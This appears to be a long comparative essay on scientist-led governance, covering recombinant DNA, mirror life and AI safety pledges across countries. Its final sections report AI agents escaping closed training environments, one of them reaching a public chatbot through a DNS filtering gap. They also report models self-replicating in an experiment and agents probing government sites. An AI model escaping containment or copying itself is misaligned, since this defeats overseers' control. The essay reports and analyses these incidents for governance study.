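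The signatories had a lot of scientific authority. They included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to a Think Global Health article by two of them. By main institution, 24 of the 38 worked in the United States, five in Britain, three in China, and one each in India, France, Brazil, Singapore, Germany and Japan. One of the Chinese signatories, Chenli Liu, is now president of the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The signatories also named a code of conduct from Tianjin as one of their models, so governance models no longer move only from the West to China.

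Adamala and colleagues reject Asilomar's 1975 solution of deliberately weakening bacteria, because other people could fairly easily engineer the safeguards out of a weakened mirror bacterium once it existed. They therefore want nobody to make a mirror bacterium. They ask funders not to support such work, and they want to stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also recommend considering new laws and checks on who buys the ingredients. They would let research continue on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

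Mirror life is therefore only partly a test of scientist-led governance. Scientists defined the danger and proposed limits, but they did not claim that self-restraint would be enough. Many of the roughly 100 experts who met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 thought self-regulation inadequate, according to a press report reposted by Slashdot in *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. But opinion is not settled. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Ireland (*Danger in the mirror*, 2026) that scientists and officials tend to favour self-regulation at first and change their minds after working through possible scenarios.

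### Who has acted on it

The researchers themselves have stopped, as far as anyone can tell. Kate Adamala, who had shared the first American grant for this work, says in the same press report that virtually everyone interested in building mirror cells has agreed not to. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) likewise reports no known group that was trying, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects. The researchers showed real restraint in giving up a long-standing ambition, but stopping was also fairly easy because success was at least a decade away and no company depended on it.

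Private funders have gone further than public ones. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies have announced that they will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was still disappointed that no major scientific body had imposed one.

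Governments have mostly listened and held discussions. The scientists briefed the White House, the British and Singaporean governments and the United Nations before they published. The British government has since committed to working on the risk, including through international talks, according to the biosecurity newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026). The WHO (2026) published questions and answers in February. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that American policymakers should start on legislation and treaties now because these take so long. No country appears to have passed a law specifically against mirror life.

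The evidence from China is mixed. Glass told Ornes that the group had talked to the Chinese government only "indirectly". Early in 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, reaffirmed a "shared view" that mirror organisms should never exist, and called for national and international frameworks. The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* came out of unofficial talks and binds neither government, though CACDA would hardly have signed it against Beijing's wishes. A review by Yahan Chen, Yangyang Han and colleagues, several of them at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, proposes controls that vary with the level of risk.

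Ting Zhu of Westlake University, the best-known Chinese researcher in the field, disagrees with much of the campaign. Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, says that a mirror organism "lies far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature and might deprive patients of useful drugs. The dispute is sharpest over mirror ribosomes, the cell's machinery for making proteins. Adamala would set the limit on research there, because she thinks getting from a mirror ribosome to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes as a better way to manufacture medicines. His lab's website lists a 2022 paper on making mirror versions of ribosomal RNA, a main component of the ribosome.

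The disagreement is not simply between China and the West. Three Chinese scientists signed the warning, while Andy Ellington of the University of Texas ranks mirror life at "about position 382" among threats to humanity. Some sceptics point out that sugars called glycans already occur in both forms and that immune systems can recognise both. Fady also considers the evidence on immunity less certain than that on antibiotics, and wants laboratory tests that would not require building a mirror organism. Until someone does them, Zhu can reasonably say that others are asking him to give up a useful tool because of an untested prediction. The agreement has held where nobody has to sacrifice much, but it does not yet cover ribosomes, where a working laboratory would have to stop its research.

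Russia is largely absent, and none of the 38 authors worked there. In October 2026 the state news agency RIA Novosti published Zakhar Andreev's *Слишком опасно* ("Too Dangerous"), which reported the danger. Its headline included a Russian expert's warning that a total ban would only do harm.

### Who gets invited

In February 2025 about 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. Cobb, who took part, writes that the organisers deliberately included people from China and the Global South, both absent in 1975, as well as social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous groups. A fifth of those present were young researchers, whose questions about equity and access led to some of the most combative discussions.

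The wider guest list changed the subjects under discussion. One of the five themes was public involvement, and some participants wanted communities to control how companies exploit their genetic resources. But participants could not agree on one statement for the whole meeting, or even one for each theme. Instead, any text that a tenth of them (about 30 people) supported could be released as an "entreaty". One entreaty opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Making Science Public objects that, despite the wider guest list, the public was still mainly an audience.

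The 1975 conference dealt with one technique, while the 2025 meeting covered subjects from bioweapons to the revival of extinct animals. This broader scope may help explain why the 2025 meeting reached no joint commitment, so the mix of people can't be assumed to be the cause. Even so, some of the hardest subjects never came up for debate, including the editing of human embryos. Cobb also doubts that such a diverse meeting will happen again soon, given the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes. If he is right, the host country's politics can decide who helps to write an international norm.

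Shobita Parthasarathy objects to leaving such rules to technical experts. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (2025), she said the scientists at the original conference overlooked subjects such as the concentration of agriculture in fewer hands and the privatisation of public knowledge. These matter a great deal to poorer countries, which may have to buy seeds and drugs from foreign patent holders. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale also wants people other than researchers to have a say. One reason, he told Michigan Public in *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), is that the tools are now too cheap and widespread for a small group of experts to keep control, as it more or less could in 1975.

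The campaign against mirror life is open to some of this criticism. No signatory's main institution was in Africa, and India and Brazil had one signatory each. Much of the later discussion also depends on one organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which several of the authors helped to found. Its funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Sloan Foundation. It hosted the Paris conference (AMR.Solutions, 2025) and has supported sessions for immunologists and national ethics councils. Agreement among participants at these meetings is therefore not fully independent confirmation of the warning. COGENE's surveys in the 1970s had a similar weakness.

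The fund also provides the secretariat for a group that is drafting policy recommendations. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, the group's four co-chairs are Chenli Liu; the president of the European Research Council; a former head of the American drug regulator; and Wilmot James, a former South African member of parliament who now works at Brown University. This leadership is broader than Asilomar's, though all four are from the scientific or political elite. In July 2026 the fund was also planning a meeting with Africa's national science academies, about a year and a half after the warning proposed what nobody should be allowed to build.

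## Which conditions for transfer survive a comparison of countries

Recombinant DNA is still the best test of when scientist-led governance transfers, because dozens of governments had to respond to the same technique within about five years. Gene editing and mirror life have produced far fewer national decisions to compare. The proposed conditions for transfer are public trust, a low industry stake and weak mass politics. Comparing nine fairly well-documented countries provides a rough test of whether each condition affects transfer.

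### How each condition would work

When the public trusts what scientists say about risk, it has little reason to watch them. Ministers then gain nothing by stepping in, and a committee of researchers can decide alone. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005), a comparison of Britain, Germany and the United States, describes how this trust failed in Britain. In 1996 the British public learned that official experts had wrongly predicted that mad cow disease would not pass from cattle to people, and had concealed their own doubts. Shoppers turned away from genetically modified food. The government then appointed a broader advisory commission and held a national debate before it approved a modified crop. Yet when Jasanoff was writing, the British public still trusted the authority that licensed embryo research. Trust can evidently differ between two branches of biology in one country, so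 a good survey would ask about a particular technique and regulator before any dispute began.

The claim about industry is that rules are more credible when researchers hold no shares and no firm is waiting for a product. Outsiders then have little reason to suspect that the rules protect somebody's profits, and nobody will spend much money on weakening them. Wright supports this claim with evidence that controls loosened as companies invested. The commercial stake could be measured by investment, patents and the number of safety committee members with company ties. It was never zero in the United States. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* traces disputes over commercialisation to the 1970s, when gene cloning was still a prospect and two of Paul Berg's graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow, were planning some of the first experiments.

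Where mass politics is weak, decisions would stay with experts because nobody else is organised to take them. Whether experts keep control may also depend on how people describe the problem. Gottweis, in *Governing Molecules*, stresses the role of narratives in policy on genetic engineering. On that view, biologists keep control as long as most people accept a story about laboratory safety, and lose it when a story about nature or corporate power takes over. Wright similarly argues that Asilomar set the pattern for later policy by treating the issues as technical. *Getting democracy wrong*, a critical article from 2024, notes that people often cite the Asilomar model as a success at containing public controversy. Asking whether any organisation outside science could stop an experiment or force a law would reveal more about the strength of mass politics than counting bills, lawsuits and union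 demands.

### Scoring nine countries

The best evidence on trust comes from a European Commission poll, published in 1977, of 9,000 people in the Community's nine member countries, including Britain, France, West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands. *Public Attitudes to Science* (Europhysics News, 1977) reports that 69% called science one of the most important factors in improving daily life, although 67% also thought its civilian uses could have very dangerous consequences. Answers were "remarkably standard" across countries. Yet the five countries named here later produced all four outcomes: adopted, adapted, resisted and replaced.

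The poll is a crude measure because its questions were about science in general. Someone could admire medical research and still want a law on gene splicing. *Euro-Barometer 10.A* (Rabier and Inglehart), a follow-up survey in late 1978, also covered the relationship between science and government, so its country figures might give a more precise score.

The Netherlands shows how the scoring works. The Dutch were part of the consensus in the 1977 poll, so trust scores "yes". Dutch industry had some interest in the technique, but the country had only seven laboratories, so a low industry stake scores "partly". Unions and left-wing parties had persuaded the government to hold up the research, so weak mass politics scores "no". If trust were enough, Dutch scientists should have kept control, and if the industry stake were decisive, they should have done at least as well as the Swiss, who had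 much larger drug companies. Only the claim about mass politics predicts that they would lose control, as they did for several years. A new government then eased the restrictions, and there is no sign that public trust or industry's interest changed at the same time.

The other scores in the table are also judgements from the historical record, for about 1978. "Yes" means that the condition held.

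| | Public trust | Low industry stake | Weak mass politics | Outcome by 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Partly | No | No | Kept its own arrangement, with some local laws |
| Britain | Yes | Partly | Partly | Adapted |
| France | Yes | Partly | Yes | Adopted |
| West Germany | Yes | Partly | Partly | Replaced (1990) |
| Denmark | Yes | No | Unknown | Replaced (1986) |
| Netherlands | Yes | Partly | No | Resisted, then adapted |
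| Switzerland | Unknown | No | Yes | Adopted |
| Japan | Partly | Partly | Yes | Adapted |
| Soviet Union | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Adopted for civilian research, with legal force |

A condition is necessary if the arrangement never lasts without it, and sufficient if the arrangement always lasts where the condition holds.

Trust was not enough to keep scientists in charge. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands had as much of it as France, at least by the Commission's measure, but their scientists lost control. Trust may still be necessary, because no country in the table clearly lacked it while leaving its researchers in charge. But nobody has comparable figures for Switzerland or the Soviet Union, two of the most important cases.

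A low industry stake was not necessary, since American and Swiss scientists kept most of their authority even though companies had a lot to gain. It is almost impossible to say whether a low stake is sufficient, because only the Soviet Union fully met the condition, and its government had a military interest that mattered far more.

Weak mass politics survives the comparison best. None of the four countries with weak mass politics had a special statute by 1991, so the condition looks sufficient to keep a legislature out, at least while it lasts. It was not strictly necessary for that, because the United States had local campaigns, activist scientists and a series of bills in Congress, and still passed no federal law. It was also not sufficient to keep researchers in charge, because Japanese ministries took much of the authority without great public pressure.

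The American exception suggests a narrower condition. Scientists seem to have kept control where no organised opponent was in a position to get the work stopped or a law passed. Opponents won in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where five city council votes could stop an experiment, and lost in Washington, where a bill had to pass two chambers. Dutch opponents needed only to persuade ministers. This condition fits the nine countries better than "weak mass politics" does, but it was drawn from those same countries, so they cannot also be used to test it.

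Some of these results depend on doubtful scores. The French industry score rests on little evidence. Ministers made Britain's 1978 regulations under a general Act, but if they were counted as a special law, Britain would move to "replaced". This would not undermine the finding about weak mass politics, because British unions already had a say in 1978. Raising the Swiss industry score to "partly" would leave the United States as the only case showing that scientists can keep control despite a large commercial stake.

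### West Germany before and after 1983

Britain and West Germany have identical scores for 1978 but different outcomes, so later events must explain part of the difference. West Germany is a useful case because its constitution, main companies and central safety committee stayed much the same while the politics around them changed.

In the 1970s, a small circle of scientists and officials discussed genetic engineering in West Germany. Schmidt (2022), in *Die ungeklärten Gefahrenpotentiale der Gentechnologie* ("The Unresolved Potential Dangers of Genetic Engineering"), explains that the research ministry held closed expert hearings to avoid a dispute like the one over nuclear power. After entering parliament in 1983, the Greens needed public support to strengthen their position against the other parties. They hired their own scientific staff and demanded an immediate end to state funding for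 genetic engineering. They and the Social Democrats also requested the parliamentary inquiry that began in 1984, with nine members of parliament and eight outside experts. Williams (*In West Germany, Biotechnology Faces Its Day Of Reckoning*) writes that the inquiry's report recommended a total ban on releasing engineered organisms.

The critics also gained scientists of their own, so biologists could no longer dismiss them as people who did not understand the science. Regine Kollek had worked at a virology institute in Hamburg, studying how cancer develops. She left in 1984 because she was unwilling to help make material that could cause disease in humans, and went on to join the inquiry's staff. In March 1986 she and two other biologists, Beatrix Tappeser and Günter Altner, held a symposium in Heidelberg on the dangers of genetic engineering. Schmidt calls it the first prominent scientific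 meeting on the subject in West Germany that the research ministry and its circle of experts had not organised.

If we scored West Germany again for 1988, the score for weak mass politics would fall from "partly" to "no". The trust score would barely change, since Gill found West Germans only slightly more suspicious than other Europeans. This supports the claim about mass politics and counts against the one about trust. But the industry score would also fall to "no", so this case can't separate the effect of mass politics from that of industry. The first genetically engineered drug reached the German market in 1984, and a company first applied to build a production plant at about the same time.

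Switzerland helps to separate the effect of a powerful industry from that of organised opposition. It too had large drug companies throughout the 1980s, but organised opposition grew there only in the 1990s, and the statute came in 2003. In both countries the law followed the growth of opposition rather than the arrival of a powerful industry. The comparison is imperfect because Switzerland was outside the European Community and had a constitutional obstacle to a federal law.

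A different explanation is that Germans were always likely to want a law. Jasanoff (2005) compared policies on abortion, fertility treatment, stem cells and genetically modified crops, and found lasting national styles. In governing innovation, Americans relied mostly on the market, the British on expert bodies, and the Germans on strict legislation. GEN (2005), a biotechnology trade magazine, adds that Germans were cautious about political and ethical unknowns as well as scientific ones. This explanation fits the 1990 Act but not the earlier period. In 1981 the West German government dropped its bill and relied on voluntary agreements, while every British laboratory already had a legal duty to report its experiments.

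Memory of Nazi eugenics also doesn't fully explain the timing of German legislation. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt 2025) argues that the German debate started earlier than is usually thought. Leading scientists discussed how biology might remake humanity at a symposium in London in 1962, and West German philosophers, sociologists and biologists soon attacked such ideas as a continuation of Nazi policy. Brandt explains well why the German debate of the 1980s was so much fiercer than in France, Britain or the United States, and why people kept connecting work on bacteria with cloning and test-tube babies. But if these fears were already strong in the 1960s, they cannot alone explain why a law failed in 1981 and passed in 1990. The Greens and the critical scientists helped bring those fears into parliament.

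### Other explanations

The field was small enough for many of its leaders to know each other, but this did not protect scientists' authority, so the field's size probably does not explain the outcomes without reference to politics. In 1971, Berg later recalled, about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily debated the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering over beer until midnight. About fifty biologists from twelve countries discussed the hazards again near Basel the next year. In late 1975 Ephraim Anderson taught European biologists to handle dangerous microbes in two classes of three. These details from Cassata and de Chadarevian help to explain why the rules spread so fast and why biologists could expect each other to obey them. But Dutch scientists lost control even though their country had only seven laboratories, and American scientists kept it in one of the largest research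 communities.

Control of research funding does not explain who kept authority either, because it helps whoever has it. It strengthened biologists in the United States and ministers in the Netherlands, while Swiss scientists stayed in charge without it. American funders also had less to enforce over time. *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, the 1984 survey for Congress, reports that more than 85% of American work was done at the lowest containment levels and that local committees did virtually all the monitoring.

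Falling estimates of the risk reached all nine countries at about the same time, so they cannot explain why the countries diverged. They do help to explain why proposals for binding rules failed in Congress, in West Germany and in the European Community between 1977 and 1982, just as biologists were becoming less worried. Denmark and West Germany then legislated when laboratory work seemed safer than ever, but by that time the argument was also about factories and fields. Gottweis (1999), in *Genetic Engineering, Scientific-Industrial Revolution and Democratic Imagination*, quotes a prediction from an editorial in *Science* that the greatest global impact would come from changing the DNA of plants. Reassuring results about a weakened gut bacterium could not show whether a modified crop was safe.

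A credible threat of legislation has more support. The 1984 survey credits the scientists' fairly strict guidelines with helping to forestall a law in Congress, and the threat of a law helped to make German drug companies comply. Both scientists and firms behaved better when they feared legislation. This complicates the case for weak mass politics, because some political pressure may strengthen scientist-led governance by making the threat believable, even though too much will replace that governance with a statute. The threat was not necessary everywhere, since Swiss researchers accepted their rules when a federal law was unlikely.

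Membership of the European Community mattered mainly after 1990, when the directives required every member to legislate. In a table for 1993, France would move to "replaced", although French politics had changed little. Japan and Switzerland, which were outside the Community, did not legislate until 2003. But membership cannot explain the Danish law of 1986, and Gill concluded that West Germany would have legislated without the directives.

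The last rival explanation is the absence of a security stake. Only the Soviet Union is known to have run a secret weapons programme based on the technique, so the comparison rests on one country. But the mechanism, secrecy, is much clearer than those of the other explanations, and neither public trust nor a low industry stake can offset it. Of the conditions considered here, this one is the most likely to be necessary, at least for rules meant to cover all of a country's research.

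### When companies want a law

In the late 1970s, commercial interests often helped scientist-led governance, contrary to the assumption behind the claim about industry. American and German companies helped scientists defeat proposed laws. A large industry stake made the scientists' restraint less credible, as Wright would expect, but it also gave them a wealthy ally against legislation.

The alliance weakened in West Germany when Hoechst could not get secure permission for its insulin plant. The 1984 survey for Congress helps explain why. It assessed each country's rules by how much they restricted companies and how uncertain they were, because either could put a firm at a disadvantage. Voluntary guidelines restrict companies very little, but they don't give a company legal permission it can rely on in court, as Hoechst found.

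Swiss companies had no such reason to want a law, because they could move to larger volumes under the voluntary rules. Whether firms wanted a law therefore seems to have depended on what they could do without one.

Legal certainty may also explain why local rules helped the biotechnology industry around Boston, since a company opening a laboratory in Cambridge after 1977 could at least find out what the city required. Scheffler finds that many communities there took part in the disputes and asked broader questions than the biologists had asked in 1975. Industry could tolerate this broader participation, but scientists no longer led the governance.

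### Too few countries, and too much copying

Nine countries are too few to test this many explanations. Three conditions that are each either present or absent have eight possible combinations, and allowing "partly" makes 27, before rival explanations are added. Three cells in the table are unknown, and a historian who already knows how each country ended up may score the uncertain ones to match the outcome.

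The nine are not independent either. According to the 1984 survey, national rules were similar because scientists from many countries helped draft them and most countries followed the American lead. EMBO pushed most of western Europe in the same direction. Even Britain started from shared advice. Ashby's working party included six EMBO members, although Huzair stresses that Britain's discussions began separately from the American ones. In July 1975 EMBO's delegates recommended the working party's report, together with the Asilomar statement, as interim guidance for European scientists.

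This weakens some comparisons more than others. If five governments copy the same containment table, that is roughly one piece of evidence that the table was persuasive. One of them gave unions a vote and another did not, and EMBO had much less influence over that choice. Differences in who decided are therefore better evidence about national conditions than similarities in technical rules. Russell concluded that scientists kept a dominant influence on decisions across borders despite the political controversy, but that is partly a finding about one international network.

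Cause and effect may also run both ways. According to the 1984 survey, American biologists gained public confidence by bringing other experts and the public into their decisions. Hurlbut notes that people remember Asilomar as having strengthened trust. If so, trust was partly a result of the arrangement, and a poll taken after 1976 cannot show that trust existed beforehand. Mass politics and industry also affected each other. Plans for factories gave German campaigners something to oppose, and their lawsuits changed what the companies wanted.

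The outcomes in the table show who kept authority, but not whether they used it well. The survey's analysts acknowledged that they should have weighed each country's restrictions against the harm avoided, but the data did not exist. No recombinant organism is known to have caused an epidemic under Japan's strict rules, Switzerland's voluntary ones or Germany's statute, so the record would look the same whether a committee had judged the danger correctly or badly misjudged it.

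## What AI researchers and developers have tried, in the West and in China

AI researchers have invoked Asilomar by name. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only AI conference at the same site, where participants drew up 23 voluntary principles. Thousands of people later signed them, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but the drafters did not define cutting corners or say who would check for it. The 2017 principles therefore gave regulators much less specific guidance than the 1975 statement had.

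Two years later, in May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute supported by the science ministry and the city government, published a Chinese counterpart, the Beijing AI Principles. Its partners included Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The fifteen principles also warned against a harmful race and encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About three weeks later, an expert committee under the science ministry issued eight national principles. The Californian and Chinese texts had much in common, but the state was involved in the Chinese effort from the start.

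In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. They included Elon Musk and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading developer stopped training more powerful systems, and Musk launched an AI company the same year.

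Some signatories of the Berg letter had their own experiments to stop, but most of the 2023 signatories were not training a large model. According to Harvard International Review, the biologists of 1975 mostly worked at academic institutions, while most AI developers work for companies. A computer science professor can refuse to do certain research, and an employee can resign, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, but neither can halt a training run that a company's managers want to continue.

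### Agreements between Chinese and Western scientists

In October 2023 Bengio and Russell met Chinese colleagues at Ditchley Park in England for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Chinese conveners were Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua who has won the Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu also at Tsinghua. The group asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

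The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the most specific list of prohibitions. The participants, who now included Hinton, proposed five "red lines":

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
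- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- None should consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross the other lines.

This resembles the 1974 request, which also named what people should not do. But a biologist knew before starting whether an experiment involved a tumour virus, while a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. A rule about a system's abilities therefore requires tests, and somebody has to decide which tests count.

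In December 2024, in an early attempt to apply one of the red lines, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves in an experiment. They concluded that the models had crossed the line on self-replication. But the researchers had instructed the models to copy themselves, so one could argue that a human had approved, which the red line allows. Neither company withdrew its model, and the people who drew the red lines could not force them to.

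At later dialogues, the scientists asked more of governments. In Venice in September 2024, they proposed agreements on preparing for AI emergencies and international research on how to verify safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to require safety assurances from developers and to set red lines that countries could check. I know of no government that has adopted these proposals as a package.

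The dialogues show that senior Chinese and Western researchers can agree on what would be dangerous. Some Chinese participants also have access to officials. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed the Beijing statement, chaired the expert committee behind China's 2019 national principles. EMBO's members had similar access in the 1970s, but they could also offer national committees a finished rulebook.

Two other projects aimed to build shared knowledge. For one of them, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Chinese universities. The Singapore Consensus sets out their research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems after release. It focuses on work that rivals could share without giving up a commercial advantage,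 such as better ways of measuring risk. This made it easy to support, because nobody had to stop anything they were already doing.

Governments decided to create the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, with an advisory panel of nominees from some 30 countries, including China and the United States. The report summarises the evidence and, by design, recommends no policies. A second edition followed in February 2026 without American backing, which suggests that even an agreement about facts depends on governments wanting one.

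In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence made a much blunter demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Zhang signed, as did Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the American nationalist Steve Bannon, and the number of signatories later passed 100,000. The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign. Unlike the organisers of Asilomar, the drafters gave the public a say in when the work could resume. They did not say who would judge whether there was a scientific consensus, and neither had the organisers of the 2015 summit on gene editing.

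Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Yao and Zhang took part in many of these efforts, so the documents are not independent evidence of agreement. Few of the most frequent signatories were running the companies they hoped to restrain.

### What companies promised

Companies made promises of their own in 2024, first at an international summit in Seoul and then through a Chinese industry body.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
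|---|---|---|
| Organiser | British and South Korean governments | AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close ties to the industry ministry |
| First signatories | 16 companies, including Zhipu from China | 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent |
| Main promises | Publish a safety framework that defines intolerable risks | Set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, be more open |
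| Promise to stop | Yes, if a company cannot keep a model's risks below its own thresholds | No |
| Deadline | February 2025 | None |

Four companies joined the Seoul commitments later, including MiniMax and 01.AI from China. By the deadline, roughly a dozen of the twenty companies had published frameworks, though xAI had issued only a draft. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

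Western companies therefore did better on the promise that outsiders could check most easily. Compliance with the other promises is harder to judge. In 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments. The commitment to stop has a deeper weakness, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

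Chinese companies disclosed less, and their promises were vaguer, so breaches are hard to identify. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing it. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave both DeepSeek and Zhipu a failing grade for safety. The institute acknowledged that its grades rewarded voluntary disclosure, which is less customary in China, where developers also face more direct regulation. The low grades are therefore stronger evidence that the companies were secretive than that they were reckless.

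Some of the Western promises have since gained legal backing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to Californian and European law, so the company is no longer completely free to choose what the framework contains.

Companies can also ask others to act. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI. The letter called for "collective action" to secure critical infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Hospitals and water companies would have to do much of that work.

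### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI did stop some of its own work a few weeks later. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent was training on a search task in an environment meant to be closed, with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The agent reached a public chatbot through a gap the company had left in its filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses.

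The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), citing OpenAI's disclosure, that automatic monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the training run and decided not to restart it. It planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on task, although the old run had already penalised this kind of escape.

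OpenAI then widened the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes an OpenAI report explaining that the company's safety case had wrongly assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate.

During the pause, which lasted until 1 October, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Towards safety cases* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI conceded that it could not yet make a safety case as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear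 power.

OpenAI described the resulting system on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which separates research, use by its own staff and release to the public. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. According to the Japanese summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitors detect that its model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

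The sequence is close to that of 1974 to 1976, when researchers noticed a hazard, stopped, wrote containment rules and resumed. In one respect OpenAI had a better reason to stop than Berg's committee did, because its agent had actually escaped.

The biologists who paused in 1974 waited for an international meeting before they resumed, whereas OpenAI decided when to stop, what to repair and when the repair was good enough, all within eleven days. It kept selling its public products throughout. Its pause did not bind anyone else, although Anthropic had also taken some steps after its own models broke out of test environments that summer. The Beijing newspaper reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

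This was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and the company expected to "hit pause" again, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Condon also reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. President Trump, who had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The 1974 moratorium, by contrast, had official backing in Britain. When no government will hold its rivals to the same terms, a company has a reason to keep its own pause short, even if it would accept a general slowdown.

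### The cryptography findings

The other episode began with the mathematics of encryption, which protects messages and payments using math problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Engineers are now replacing much of today's encryption with "post-quantum" methods, which rely on different problems and should withstand quantum computers.

In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because people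 were still choosing new cryptographic standards.

Other findings touched encryption already in use, and the companies handled them very differently. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the American government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was alarmed, and the administration asked the companies to pause. One fear was that China might steal the work.

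On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption for national security systems. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not mention a pause.

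Yet there probably was a pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which two unnamed sources said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic stopped in October, and Google's research had almost stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The joint statement doesn't contradict either account, because a company can both restrict what it has found and stop looking for more.

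According to the same Reuters report, the NSA was by then considering further measures, including security clearances for people doing sensitive work and a chance for the agency to see any significant finding first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

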